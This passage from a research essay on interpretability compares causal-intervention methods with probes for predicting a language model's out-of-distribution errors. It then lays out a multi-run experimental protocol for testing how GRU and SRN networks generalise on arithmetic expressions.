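In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict which answers a single network, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would get wrong on five tasks and ten kinds of altered input. They first used interventions to locate the variables that the model relied on for familiar inputs. For each new input, they copied the value of such a variable into several familiar inputs and checked whether the answers changed as the proposed algorithm predicted. If so, they predicted that the model would answer the new input correctly.

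On familiar prompts for the price-range task, an ordinary probe at the last position ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the causal method. After a change in the currency format, the probe's score fell to 63 per cent, while the causal method's fell to 86 per cent. The causal method gave the best predictions for eight of the ten kinds of altered input.

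Causal evidence was clearly more useful here than in the bracket experiment, but the two studies predicted different things. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues predicted which of two rules a whole network would follow, and a side effect of learning a rule can be enough to predict that. Huang and colleagues predicted whether one network would succeed on a particular input, so it mattered whether the network was still using the relevant variable.

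### A test for the arithmetic networks

Any test of the 2018 claim would need many training runs. In the bracket task, changing only the initial weights or the order of the data could shift a network's accuracy on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) reports that LSTMs trained on the same language from different initial weights often generalised to different lengths. A good explanation should account for such differences between the arithmetic networks as well as the success of the best GRU.

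With 20 GRUs and 20 SRNs, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Fit the classifiers for each network using only the training lengths. Record how accurately they read the running total and the mode, and whether the errors look like random drift, shrinkage or sudden changes of sign.
2. Include expressions on which the strategies predict different intermediate values or different levels of difficulty. In a right-branching L9 expression with only plus signs, for example, a recursive network still has to store seven results, while a cumulative network never has to change its mode.
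3. Write down which networks should do worst on L8 and L9, and on which expressions, before testing them.
4. Compare these predictions with simpler ones based on each network's error at L7.

The last step matters because ordinary test error can already predict generalisation well. In the counting experiments, El-Naggar and colleagues found that error on new sequences of familiar lengths explained 51 per cent of the variation in where LSTMs first failed. It explained only 22 per cent for GRUs, which leaves more variation that internal evidence might explain. With just 20 GRUs, however, a correlation between classifier scores and L9 error would have to be at least about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

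Successful predictions would make the classifiers useful even if they had found only a side effect of good training. To show that the strategy explains generalisation, a researcher would also have to change the suspected cause. If mistakes in the mode cause the extra error on L9, correcting the mode inside the GRU whenever it goes wrong should remove most of that error. If the error remained, an inaccurate mode could still help to identify networks that generalise badly, but it would not be the cause.
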